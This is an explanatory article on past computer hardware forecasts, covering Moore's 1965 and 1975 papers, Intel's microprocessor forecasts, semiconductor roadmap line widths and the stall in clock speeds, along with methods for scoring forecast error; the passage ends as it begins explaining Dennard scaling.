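# Forecasts of Computer Hardware and How They Turned Out

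## What hardware forecasts predict and how they are scored

A hardware forecast predicts what computers will be like at a later date, such as how many transistors a chip will hold, how fast it will run, or how much a given amount of computing will cost. Engineers, chip makers, futurists and hobbyists have published such forecasts since 1965. Many of the dates they named have passed, so those forecasts can be compared with the hardware that manufacturers sold.

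The comparison matters partly because some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on forecasts of hardware. A prominent example is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, projected how fast the supply of computing would grow, and calculated that supply would meet the requirement in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog retrospective from 2026, puts that date about twenty years too late. It attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of software progress and finds the projected price of computing fairly accurate. That was one forecast over a few years, and a longer run of hardware forecasts gives a better idea of how often they are accurate. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked fifteen specialists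 what research on AI forecasting should come first, and checking existing forecasts ranked near the top. The paper also identifies computer hardware as a trend that had been unusually regular over the long term.

### The quantities

The transistor count is the number of electronic switches on one chip. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). These two figures aren't enough to work out how long a job will take, because processors differ in how much they do per cycle. Engineers therefore also time processors on a fixed set of real programs, known as a benchmark. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and speed in scientific and AI work is usually measured in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). Computing per dollar is the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and operations per joule is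 the number of operations a processor does with each joule of energy.

For decades these quantities mostly improved together. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. Until about 2005, heat also stayed manageable as transistors shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling. So it was easy to talk about "computers getting faster" without choosing a unit.

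Two desktop processors from 2006 show that performance can rise while clock speed and transistor count fall. In July of that year, Intel launched the Core 2 Duo E6700. Intel reported in a fact sheet that the new chip scored 40 percent higher than the older Pentium D 960 on a benchmark of integer programs, with two copies running at once. The new chip had a slower clock and, according to Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*, fewer transistors.

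| | Pentium D 960 | Core 2 Duo E6700 | New / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | 376 million | 291 million | 0.77 |
| Clock speed | 3.60 GHz | 2.66 GHz | 0.74 |
| Benchmark speed (old chip = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Benchmark speed per dollar, June price of old chip | $530 | $530 | 1.4 |
| Benchmark speed per dollar, late July price of old chip | $316 | $530 | 0.83 |

The last two rows differ only in the date of the Pentium D 960 price they use. According to CDRinfo's *Intel Cuts Processor Prices by Half* (2006), that price dropped from $530 to $316 on the day the new chips came out. The E6700 gave 40 percent more speed per dollar than the Pentium D 960 at its June price of $530, but 17 percent less than the same chip at $316.

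The energy figures are even less clear. The fact sheet lists 40 percent better energy efficiency for the new chip, while the launch release from Intel (2006) lists 40 percent lower power consumption. A chip that runs 1.4 times as fast on 0.6 times the power does 2.3 times as much work per joule, not 1.4 times. All the performance figures also come from the manufacturer's launch campaign, so they are better evidence that the quantities moved in different directions than of how far they moved. Still, a 2005 forecast that the next year's desktop chips would be "40 percent better" would have been right about benchmark speed and wrong about clock speed and transistor count.

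### Exponential growth and logarithms

Hardware forecasters nearly always assume exponential growth, meaning that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. In symbols,

x(t) = x(0) · e^(g·t)

where x(0) is the starting value, t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. Moore's law, the observation that the transistor count of leading chips doubles about every two years, corresponds to g = 0.35, which is growth of about 41 percent a year.

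Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in long-range forecasts. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in one decade and about 1,000-fold in two. If it doubles every eighteen months, it grows about 100-fold in one decade and about 10,000-fold in two, so shortening the doubling time by six months raises the twenty-year forecast about tenfold.

This is why subtraction is a poor way to measure errors. A miss of 100 million transistors would have been a third of the count of a Core 2 Duo in 2006, but only about 5 percent of the count of the largest Xeon server chip that Intel introduced two years later. Percentages treat high and low forecasts unequally. Suppose one forecaster expects 100 and gets 25, while another expects 25 and gets 100. Both are off by a factor of four, but the outcome is 75 percent below the first forecast and 300 percent above the second.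 On a natural logarithmic scale, the errors are the same size, at −1.39 and +1.39.

Logarithms also let a researcher pool errors from trends that move at very different speeds. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies. At each point in time, they forecast each technology's cost using only its earlier costs, then recorded the error in the logarithm of the cost.

### Extrapolations, engineering forecasts and targets

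Published figures about future hardware look similar, but people produce them in different ways, and what a miss means depends on the method used.

An extrapolation continues a past growth rate. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as fitting a line or curve to the historical data and then extending it. Success depends on choosing a suitable curve, and the data may not be enough to identify one. The early part of an S-shaped curve, which levels off as a technology matures, is hard to tell from an exponential, which never levels off. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Research Council, 2010) adds that forecasters have to consider what drove the old trend, since extrapolation is much less useful when those drivers change substantially. When an extrapolation fails, it is therefore probably because something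 behind the trend changed or the forecaster fitted the wrong curve.

An engineering forecast starts from parts with known properties. If a new manufacturing process fits twice as many transistors into a square millimetre, and the planned chip has the same area as the old one, the transistor count will double regardless of the long-run trend. Near a product's launch, the forecaster may simply know the manufacturer's plan. Nearly four months before the Core 2 Duo came out, The Register (2006), a technology news site, reported the speeds and prices of four models. All four clock speeds were correct, as were the prices of the two more expensive models. The two cheaper models launched at prices 8 and 12 percent lower than reported and, according to Intel's launch list, had half the reported cache memory. Engineering forecasts are accurate for as far ahead as the parts are known, which is rarely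 more than a few years.

A target is a figure that an industry aims to reach, whether or not anyone expects it to succeed. The closest concept in the forecasting literature is what the National Research Council committee called backcasting, in which planners imagine a future and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The main source of hardware targets is the semiconductor industry's roadmap, a joint plan of future chip properties. It appeared as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) until 2016 and as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) since then.

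The roadmap is hard to grade because it has always mixed targets with expectations. ITRS (2001) praised the American editions of the 1990s for giving "clear targets for researchers in the outer years". *International Technology Roadmaps*, an account of the American effort, calls its table of technologies out to 2007 a projection, then describes the work behind it as developing a set of industry requirements. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* still mixes the two. Its team for logic and memory chips provides "requirements" for continued improvement over fifteen years, while its lithography chapter "predicts" what the printing of chip patterns will be able to support.

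A missed target may show only that the industry aimed high. When the industry hits a target, the forecast may look better than it was, because companies that plan around a shared number help make it come true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Moore's law predicted the industry's progress so well that the industry's trade association wrote it into the roadmap. After that, the chips matched the roadmap partly through coordination and only partly through foresight. Roadmap figures still seem worth scoring because outsiders used them as forecasts, but a bad score doesn't prove that the engineers believed the number.

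### Error factor, growth-rate error and date error

Many reviews of old forecasts mark each one right or wrong. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half were judged "good and timely", but in computers and communication the share was about 80 percent. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts judge forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020, and the average accuracy was 0.76. The score was higher when they asked only whether a forecast had pointed to a promising trend that had since made significant progress.

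Verdicts on forecasts depend heavily on how lenient the judge is. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has a reputation for 86 percent accuracy, which the blogger Luu examines. The figure comes from a tally of 147 predictions that counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were a year or two off. Without those 12, it is 78 percent. For a quantity that doubles every two years, a forecast that is a year or two off is wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

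Where a forecast contains a number and a date, three measures do better:

- Error factor = actual value / forecast value
- Growth-rate error = ln(error factor) / horizon, where the horizon is the number of years between making the forecast and the date it is about
- Date error = year in which the forecast level arrived − year named in the forecast

If a forecaster in 2000 expected computing per dollar to rise tenfold by 2010 and it rose only fourfold, the error factor, which is actual growth divided by predicted growth, would be 4/10 = 0.4. A value below 1 means that the forecast was too high.

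The growth-rate error is ln(0.4)/10 = −0.092, so the forecast was about 9 percentage points a year too fast. Subtracting the forecast growth rate, ln(10)/10 = 0.230, from the actual rate, ln(4)/10 = 0.139, gives the same result, apart from rounding. Compounded annually, the forecast growth was 26 percent a year and the actual growth was 15 percent.

The date error can't be measured until computing per dollar reaches the forecast tenfold level. If it keeps rising fourfold per decade, that happens after ln(10)/0.139 = 16.6 years, in 2016, and the date error is 6.6 years. If growth stops in 2012, the level is never reached, and graders can give only a minimum error, which grows by one year every year. Some graders avoid the wait by finding when the forecast curve passed the level actually reached in 2010. Here the curve passed fourfold in 2006, so the same forecast appears only four years off.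 Both calculations are reasonable, but their results should not appear in the same column.

Each measure leaves out information that another includes. An error factor of 0.4 is poor after five years but decent after thirty, and the growth-rate error accounts for this by dividing by the horizon. The date error depends on how fast the quantity actually grows. An error factor of 0.4 means a delay of 2.6 years if the quantity doubles every two years, and 13 years if it doubles every ten. The date error matters most to people who want to know when a machine will be affordable, and it is also the error that a slowdown increases most.

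### Choices that change a grade

The formulas are simple, but the "actual value" is not always easy to determine. In *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short*, Coffee (2006) graded his own forecast. In a 1995 talk, he had extended the trend between two Intel chips to predict an 870 MHz processor for $790 in 2005. In September 2006, he found a 2 GHz Core Duo on sale for $320. His clock speed forecast was too low by a factor of 2.3, a gap he put at 8 percent a year over eleven years. The price was 60 percent lower than he had predicted.

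The chip Coffee chose was a laptop processor, and he looked it up a year after the date in the forecast. According to Intel's list of launch dates, the chips it launched in 2005 ranged from a 1 GHz low-power Celeron to a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. Depending on the chip, Coffee's forecast was off by a factor of 1.1 to 4.4, and his growth rate by 1 to 15 percentage points a year. Comparing chips at the same price doesn't support his figure either, because the Pentium D 960, which had been selling since July for almost exactly the $316 he considered, ran at 3.6 GHz. His forecast was too low by any of these comparisons, but how far off it was depends on whether he meant the best chip or a typical one. A fair grade needs the same kind of chip at both ends of the trend.

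Roadmap figures raise the same difficulty. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) states on its title page that it disregards commercial considerations about individual products, so a grader has to decide which product on sale counts as the outcome.

Price trends depend on whether the figures are adjusted for inflation. Farmer and Lafond give the cost of a watt of solar panel as $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 310-fold fall. In constant 2013 dollars, the starting price was about $1,910 and the fall was 2,330-fold. The adjustment raises the average rate of decline from just under 10 percent a year to nearly 13 percent. For computing, the effect is smaller relative to the trend. At 2 percent inflation, nominal and constant-dollar prices differ by a factor of 1.5 after twenty years. That is small compared with a thousandfold improvement,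 but it matters when scoring a forecast that was otherwise accurate to within a factor of two.

The hardest problem to correct is that graders see only the forecasts that survived in a gradable form. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others lacked outcome data or a simple baseline for judging whether they had been easy to make. Hardware forecasts are easier to score because they often come with units, manufacturers publish specifications, and a straight continuation of the old trend provides a baseline that any cleverer method ought to beat.

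Coffee's column also has a selection problem. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Coffee wrote his column because he happened to run across his charts from 1995. Nobody knows how many similar talks left no trace, or whether their forecasts were better or worse than his.

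## Transistor counts: forecasts by Moore, Intel and the industry roadmap

The record of transistor-count forecasts depends less on luck, because the main forecasters published their numbers. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published forecasts in 1965 and 1975. Intel's engineers published theirs in 1989 and 1996, and the industry roadmap has included new figures every few years since the 1990s.

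### How manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip

A manufacturer can print finer lines, make the chip larger, or leave less of its surface unused.

Chipmakers print circuits by photolithography. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and solvents then wash away part of the coating, leaving the pattern. If the lines and gaps become half as wide, each component takes up a quarter of the area, so four times as many fit.

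A bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin a chip, so chips can grow only as fast as manufacturers reduce defects. Wiring and the insulation between components took up much of the surface of early chips, and engineers gradually redesigned the layout to use that space for components.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, estimated how much chip area, line width and layout had each contributed since 1959 to the growth in the number of components on the most complex chips. Annual doubling over those sixteen years implied a 65,000-fold increase. Larger area accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or about 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layout.

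The number of components per chip had doubled about 16 times in 16 years, with larger area accounting for 4.3 of the doublings, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.6. Moore saw no obstacle to further progress in area or line width. But he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the densest design of the time, a type of memory called a charge-coupled device (CCD), was already so tightly packed. Area and finer lines alone had given 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore's published forecast was slightly more cautious, at a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

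### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore's first forecast, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was of the number of components per chip at which each component would be cheapest. He explained that adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and, if the rate held for a decade, 65,000 by 1975.

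Moore extrapolated this from very few data points, but he checked that the result was physically possible. The printing methods of 1965 could already fit 250,000 components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of that area.

Moore said in 1975 that complexity had approximately doubled every year, which gives an error factor of about 1. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, which makes the error factor 0.5 and the growth-rate error about 7 percentage points a year. Moore's two papers also describe different chips, since the 1965 figure was for the chip with the cheapest components, while the 1975 graph shows the most complex chips and ends with a CCD memory of 16,384 bits. Even an error factor of 0.5 is very good for a forecast of thousandfold growth.

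The 1975 forecast did slightly worse. Moore expected chips with "several million components" within ten years, assuming that CCD memories would sustain the old pace of growth for a few more years. But CCD memories failed commercially because natural background radiation corrupted their data, so the slowdown he had expected by 1980 came almost at once. He predicted the new growth rate correctly, but the early slowdown made his component counts too high.

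Doubling every two years from 65,000 in 1975 gives 2.1 million in 1985. One-megabit memory chips, which reached the market at about that time, had roughly that many components, counting one transistor and one capacitor per bit. If "several million" means three to five million, the error factor is between 0.4 and 0.7. A microprocessor would give a much lower factor, since Intel's 386 had only about a quarter of a million transistors. But Moore's forecast covered chips of any kind, so the memory chip is the fairer comparison.

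### Whether Moore's law was one forecast

Moore's law arguably looks more accurate than it was, because people kept restating it. In 1965 it described the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, and in 1975 it described the most complex chips that could be made. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the 1975 graph in two widely read articles in 1977, with a label suggesting that it covered chips in general. But Moore had plotted nothing for the years between 1965 and 1968, when no product came close to the limit, and including those years would have made the line look much less regular. By the early 1980s people were applying the law to memory chips, and later to microprocessors and even processor speed.

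The forecast doubling time also changed, from one year to two. The popular press then settled on eighteen months, a figure with no clear origin. The density of memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s actually doubled about every 26 months.

Even Albert Yu, Intel's head of microprocessor products, repeated the wrong doubling time. In *The Future of Microprocessors* (1996), he gives it as approximately eighteen months, but in the same passage he writes that Intel's chips went from 250,000 transistors in 1986 to 6 million in 1996. That is a 24-fold increase, or one doubling every 26 months. Doubling every eighteen months would have produced a chip with 25 million transistors.

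The other argument is that the law partly fulfilled itself. When Japanese companies entered the memory market in the late 1970s, the first company to sell each new generation built up volume, cut its costs and set prices that latecomers had to match. Moving faster than the trend was also risky. American firms tried to make their 64-kilobit chips with techniques meant for the following generation, hit technical problems and reached the market almost two years after their Japanese rivals. Because moving too slowly or too quickly could hurt them, companies scheduled their products to match the trend.

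Moore's law was restated over the years, which is a serious objection to the idea that a single law held for decades. The objection matters less for Moore's two papers, which contain fixed numbers and dates. The idea that the forecasts were self-fulfilling can't explain much of the first decade. Moore later recalled that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around his 1975 figures. A shared plan isn't enough to make a forecast come true, since the industry's roadmap also included clock speeds that chips never reached.

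### Intel's forecasts for 1996, 2000 and 2006

In 1989, Yu and three Intel colleagues forecast the microprocessors of 1996 and 2000. In 1996, Yu assessed the forecasts for that year, revised those for 2000 and added a set for 2006. The table lists all of his figures and two later chips. The chip for 2000 is the Pentium 4, which Intel launched that November at up to 1.5 GHz. The chip for 2006 is the Core 2 Extreme X6800, the fastest of the original Core 2 chips. AnandTech, a hardware review site, describes the original Core 2 chips as dual-core parts built on Intel's 65-nanometre process. A nanometre (nm) is a thousandth of a micron.

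| | 1989 forecast for 1996 | Actual 1996 | 1989 forecast for 2000 | 1996 forecast for 2000 | Actual 2000 | 1996 forecast for 2006 | Actual 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (millions) | 8 | 6 | 50 | 40 | 42 | 350 | 291 |
| Clock speed (MHz) | 150 | 200 | 250 | 900 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,930 |
| MIPS (million instructions per second) | 100 | 400 | 700 | 2,400 | – | 20,000 | – |
| Integer benchmark (SPECint95) | 2.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 60 | – | 500 | – |
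| Line width (microns) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.065 |
| Side of chip (inches) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.58 | 1.4 | 0.47 |

MIPS ratings depend heavily on the test program, and the benchmark went out of use, so only 1996 has a score for those two rows. The error factors are:

| Actual / forecast | 1989 for 1996 | 1989 for 2000 | 1996 for 2000 | 1996 for 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
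| Transistor count | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Clock speed | 1.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| MIPS | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Integer benchmark | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Line width | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Chip area | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The four transistor forecasts were all within about 25 percent of the actual counts. Over the eleven years from 1989 to 2000, the forecast growth rate was off by less than 2 percentage points a year for transistors and by 16 for clock speed. Yu gives two clock speed forecasts for 2000, about 700 MHz in his text and 900 MHz in his table. With the lower figure, the error factor is 2.1.

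Yu expected clock speeds to increase 4.4-fold between 2000 and 2006, but they less than doubled. His forecast for 2006 was fairly close only because clock speeds in 2000 were already well above his forecast for that year.

The 20,000 MIPS figure compares with a maximum of about 23,000 for a 2.93 GHz Core 2 chip, whose two processors could each start at most four instructions per cycle. Real programs rarely come near that maximum, and a program that used only one processor could not exceed 12,000 MIPS.

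Other statements from 1989 make Intel's forecasts look less consistent. *Microprocessors circa 2000* (1989), the article by Gelsinger, Gargini and colleagues that Yu was grading, projected a total of over 2,000 MIPS from multiple processors on one chip, while Yu's table lists 700. The lower figure may be for one processor, but Yu doesn't explain it. According to MicroDesign Resources' 1997 review of old forecasts, *Vendors Take Their Best Shots*, Intel vice president Dave House predicted in conference talks in 1989 that the chip of 2000 would have 100 million transistors, twice as many as the article projected.

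House also forecast that the two generations in between would have 4 million transistors in 1993 and 22 million in late 1995 or early 1996. The review calls this "awesomely accurate", since the Pentium arrived in March 1993 with 3.3 million and the Pentium Pro in November 1995 with 21 million. But the 21 million includes a separate memory chip in the same package. Yu counted only the processor's 6 million, which makes House's error factor 0.27 rather than 0.95.

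A trade journal's 1993 forecast, reprinted in MicroDesign Resources' *Fantastic Forecasts*, fits the same pattern as Intel's. It predicted 50 million transistors and clock speeds over 500 MHz by the end of the decade. Compared with the Pentium 4, the transistor count was slightly too high and the clock speed was too low by a factor of three.

### Several processors on one chip

In House's version, the chip of 2000 would contain four general-purpose processors and two more for vector arithmetic, which applies one operation to a whole row of numbers. According to a report on Intel's white paper by the technology news site Tech Monitor, the company reasoned that every good idea proven in mainframes and minicomputers eventually moved onto the microprocessor. Memory management and virtual memory had already done so, and Intel thought multiple processors would be next.

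By 1996 Yu had concluded that this wasn't happening. Engineers were using the extra transistors to let one processor start several instructions at once, and he expected them to continue. He was right about 2000, but Intel later moved in the direction the 1989 forecast had predicted. Its first desktop chips with two processors appeared in 2005, and its first with four on one piece of silicon in 2008, eight years after the forecast date.

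### Why transistor counts came out closer than speed

A processor's speed is its clock speed multiplied by the number of instructions it completes per cycle, and engineers can improve the two separately. Yu writes that the manufacturing process had advanced much as planned, but that designers used new circuit techniques to get higher clock speeds from it, while better designs and compilers raised the number of instructions completed per cycle. The fourfold error in MIPS for 1996 breaks down into a factor of 1.3 for clock speed and 3 for instructions per cycle. Forecasters in 1989 could not have derived these factors from the width of the lines printed on a chip.

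In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) correctly predicted that Moore's law would continue for another decade, but that power limits and a shortage of instructions that can run in parallel would hold back performance.

The transistor forecasts were also accurate partly by luck. Yu expected the chip of 2006 to measure 1.4 inches on a side, or about 1,260 square millimetres. The Core 2 measured 143 square millimetres, 0.11 times the forecast. Its transistor count was still 0.83 times the forecast, because it packed 7.4 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as the forecast implied. Finer lines than Yu expected explain a factor of about 2.4 of that difference in density.

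Much of the rest was probably on-chip memory, or cache, whose identical cells pack more tightly than a processor's other circuits. The Core 2 had 4 megabytes of cache, which at the usual six transistors per bit takes about 200 million transistors, more than two-thirds of the total.

Manufacturers, then, largely choose how many transistors a chip has. Yu says he cut his forecast for 2000 from 50 million to 40 million to keep the cost of the chip reasonable, not because of a technical limit. Intel could also choose a much higher count, as it did for its dual-core Itanium 2 server chip of 2006, which had 1.72 billion transistors, nearly five times Yu's forecast for that year. The forecasts are accurate for mainstream desktop processors, the kind of chip Intel's planners knew best.

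### Predictions that shrinking would end

Forecasters have often predicted that transistors would stop shrinking, usually based on sound physics. The oldest argument is about the limits of photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns. In the late 1970s many chip makers expected the technique to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on replacements. Yu made a similar argument in 1996, writing that lines 0.1 microns wide would push optical equipment to its physical limits by 2006.

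The limit follows from a standard formula. Engineers measure fine patterns by their half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = k · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The most advanced machines of the 2000s used light of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives 36 nm. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0 2015 Edition Lithography* (2015) has the same theoretical limit and puts the practical one at about 40 nm.

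The formula is correct for a single exposure, but manufacturers got past that limit by splitting a dense pattern into steps, each of which prints or grows only some of the lines. Two steps lower the practical limit to 20 nm, and four lower it to 10 nm. Each extra step adds cost and makes alignment harder.

The other way to keep shrinking features was to use light with a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, but forecasts of when it would be ready were wrong for years. According to IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020), EUV had been on industry roadmaps since 2001 before it reached high-volume production. For years, the main obstacle was making the light bright enough. In this case, those who predicted continued shrinking were right, though many of them were wrong about how it would happen.

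IRDS (2016) predicted in a planning paper that transistors' basic dimensions would shrink more slowly and level off around 2024. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported the reasons. Transistors were running out of room for their electrical contacts, and the gate, which switches the current on and off, stops controlling the current well once it is much shorter than about 12 nm.

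This prediction was partly right. The spacing between gates has nearly stopped shrinking, but the spacing between wires was still falling slightly in 2025. Manufacturers also gained density without smaller gates by reducing the height of the standard blocks from which designers build circuits, and by replacing the upright fin inside each transistor with stacked horizontal sheets that the gate surrounds.

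An article in the magazine Asterisk predicts that by 2030 the industry will reach a limit, set by heat, on how small transistors can be. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch. Once that energy is comparable to the energy of molecules' random motion, a transistor turns on and off by itself. The article cites a 2015 estimate that this happens in silicon at a gate length of 4 to 5 nm.

The limit may well be real, but the date looks wrong. The article describes the newest transistors of its time as 3 nm, but that is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement. The 2020 roadmap gives that generation a gate length of 16 nm. The length falls to 12 nm in 2028 and stays there until the table ends in 2034. If that holds, manufacturers will stop shrinking gates well before they reach the thermal limit.

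### The roadmap's line widths

Generation names no longer correspond to any dimension, so half-pitch is a better measure for judging the roadmap's forecasts. The table shows when successive editions expected the finest wiring on logic chips to reach each half-pitch. The last column comes from IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022).

| Half-pitch of finest wiring | ITRS, 2015 edition | IRDS, 2020 edition | IRDS, 2022 edition |
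|---|---|---|---|
| 18 nm | 2017 | 2018 | – |
| 12 nm | 2019 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 10 nm | 2021 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 8 nm | between 2021 and 2024 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 6 nm | 2024 | not by 2034 | not by 2037 |

Between the 2015 and 2020 editions, the date for 18 nm slipped by one year, the date for 12 nm by three and the date for 10 nm by four. The 6 nm target disappeared.

For the outcome, the clearest figures come from benb (2025), in *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*, a forum summary of a roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the major chip makers. It puts the full pitch at 23 nm in the "3 nm" generation and 22 nm in 2025, so the half-pitches are 11.5 and 11 nm. The 2020 edition, which expected 12 nm in 2022 and 10 nm in 2025, was therefore close. The 2015 edition expected 6 nm in 2024, and the actual lines were nearly twice as wide. (For a size, an error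 factor above 1 means that the forecast was too optimistic.)

The 2028 date for 8 nm now looks too early as well. Samavedam's slides for Imec, *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, gave a pitch of 17 to 19 nm for the A14 generation and 15 to 17 nm for the next, A10, whose half-pitch would therefore be about 8 nm. Imec's 2026 charts, as reported in Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, widened the A14 pitch to 20 to 22 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* dates A14 to 2028, with volume production at TSMC starting late that year. The half-pitch in 2028 would then be 10 or 11 nm, and 8 nm would come with a later generation, probably in the early 2030s.

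The forecasts for manufacturing equipment slipped in a similar way. In 2015 the roadmap team thought the next type of EUV machine, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, could be in production use by 2021. By 2022 they expected chip makers to get it in 2024 and possibly use it in 2025. The 2015 edition also assessed three alternatives to conventional printing: stamping the pattern, writing it with electron beams, and using polymers that arrange themselves into lines. As of the 2022 edition, none had replaced conventional printing for leading-edge logic chips.

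### Chip area, memory and cost in 2026

In 1975 Moore expected lines to keep getting finer and chips to keep getting larger, but he expected the gains from clever design to run out. Fifty years later, nearly the opposite is true. Finer lines contribute little, and chip area is capped because a current machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time. The new EUV machines can expose only half that. The chip Yu forecast for 2006 would have been too large to print in one exposure. Most of the remaining gains come from layout. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) forecasts that the area per device will shrink faster than the printed dimensions, and that manufacturers will then switch from shrinking transistors to stacking them.

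The date for stacking is uncertain even within the roadmap. The 2020 lithography chapter has logic switching to three-dimensional scaling in 2031, while the summary by IRDS (2022) still gave 2025 as the target for a transition to 3D. The two documents may use "3D" in slightly different senses. Imec expects stacked transistors to become viable in its "0.7 nm" generation, in the mid-2030s.

On-chip memory, which contributed heavily to transistor counts in 2006, has almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the memory cell in TSMC's N3E process took up 0.021 square microns, the same as in N5, the previous generation. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gave the same size for the newest processes from both Intel and TSMC.

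The record in that title is for the density of whole memory blocks, at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. The cells are no smaller, so the improvement must come from the supporting circuits around them. Those circuits already take up only about a fifth of the block, which leaves little room for further savings.

In *SRAM cell scaling*, Chen attributes the problem to the spacing between gates. A memory cell is two gate spacings long and about six to eight wire spacings wide, so it can't shrink much once the gates stop getting closer together. Chen puts the minimum gate spacing somewhere above 40 nm. Imec's 2026 roadmap is consistent with this, with a spacing of 45 nm in 2028 and 42 nm from about 2030 onwards. The 2020 industry roadmap had forecast 40 nm by 2028.

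Cost per transistor, Moore's original measure, is harder to determine. In 1965 he expected it to fall tenfold in five years, and it kept falling for decades. According to Asterisk, which uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, the decline stopped in 2011 with the "28 nm" generation and costs have risen since. If so, Moore's law as he first defined it ended in 2011, although the number of transistors on the largest chips continued to grow.

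The roadmap's engineers were more optimistic. The 2017 paper that Merritt quotes says that shrinking had cut the cost of chips "so far" and would probably continue to do so until 2024. New Electronics' *The big squeeze* reports that Paolo Gargini, the roadmap's chairman, later put the cost of printing a layer with EUV at about half the cost of using the older light. Each EUV machine is more expensive, but it prints in one pass a layer that would otherwise need four. This explains how EUV slowed the rise in costs, but it doesn't show that transistors became cheaper than in the previous generation. Manufacturers don't publish the figures needed to check.

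The answer also depends on what the transistors do. An analyst at SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, calculates separate costs for logic, memory and the circuits that connect a chip to the outside, and recommends making the last two on cheaper, specialised processes. A 2021 paper the analyst co-wrote concluded that dividing a large chip into several small ones in a single package could halve its cost. As more manufacturers do this, forecasters of transistors per chip will need to specify whether they mean one piece of silicon or everything in the package. The same ambiguity moved House's score from 0.27 to 0.95.

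## Clock speed: why 10 gigahertz never came

Between July 2000 and April 2002, Intel and its executives forecast processors running at 10, 20 and 30 GHz, for dates between 2005 and 2011. Clock speeds stalled just below 4 GHz in late 2004, and in 2026 nobody sells a 7 GHz processor. Transistor counts kept growing because engineers could still make transistors smaller, but they could no longer run the smaller ones much faster without overheating the chip.

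### How Dennard scaling worked

A circuit in a processor passes on its result by charging or discharging the wires and transistors connected to its output. These behave like a small capacitor, a device that stores charge. Charging it takes energy proportional to its capacitance C and to the square of the voltage V. If that happens f times a second, the power is proportional to

P = C · V² · f

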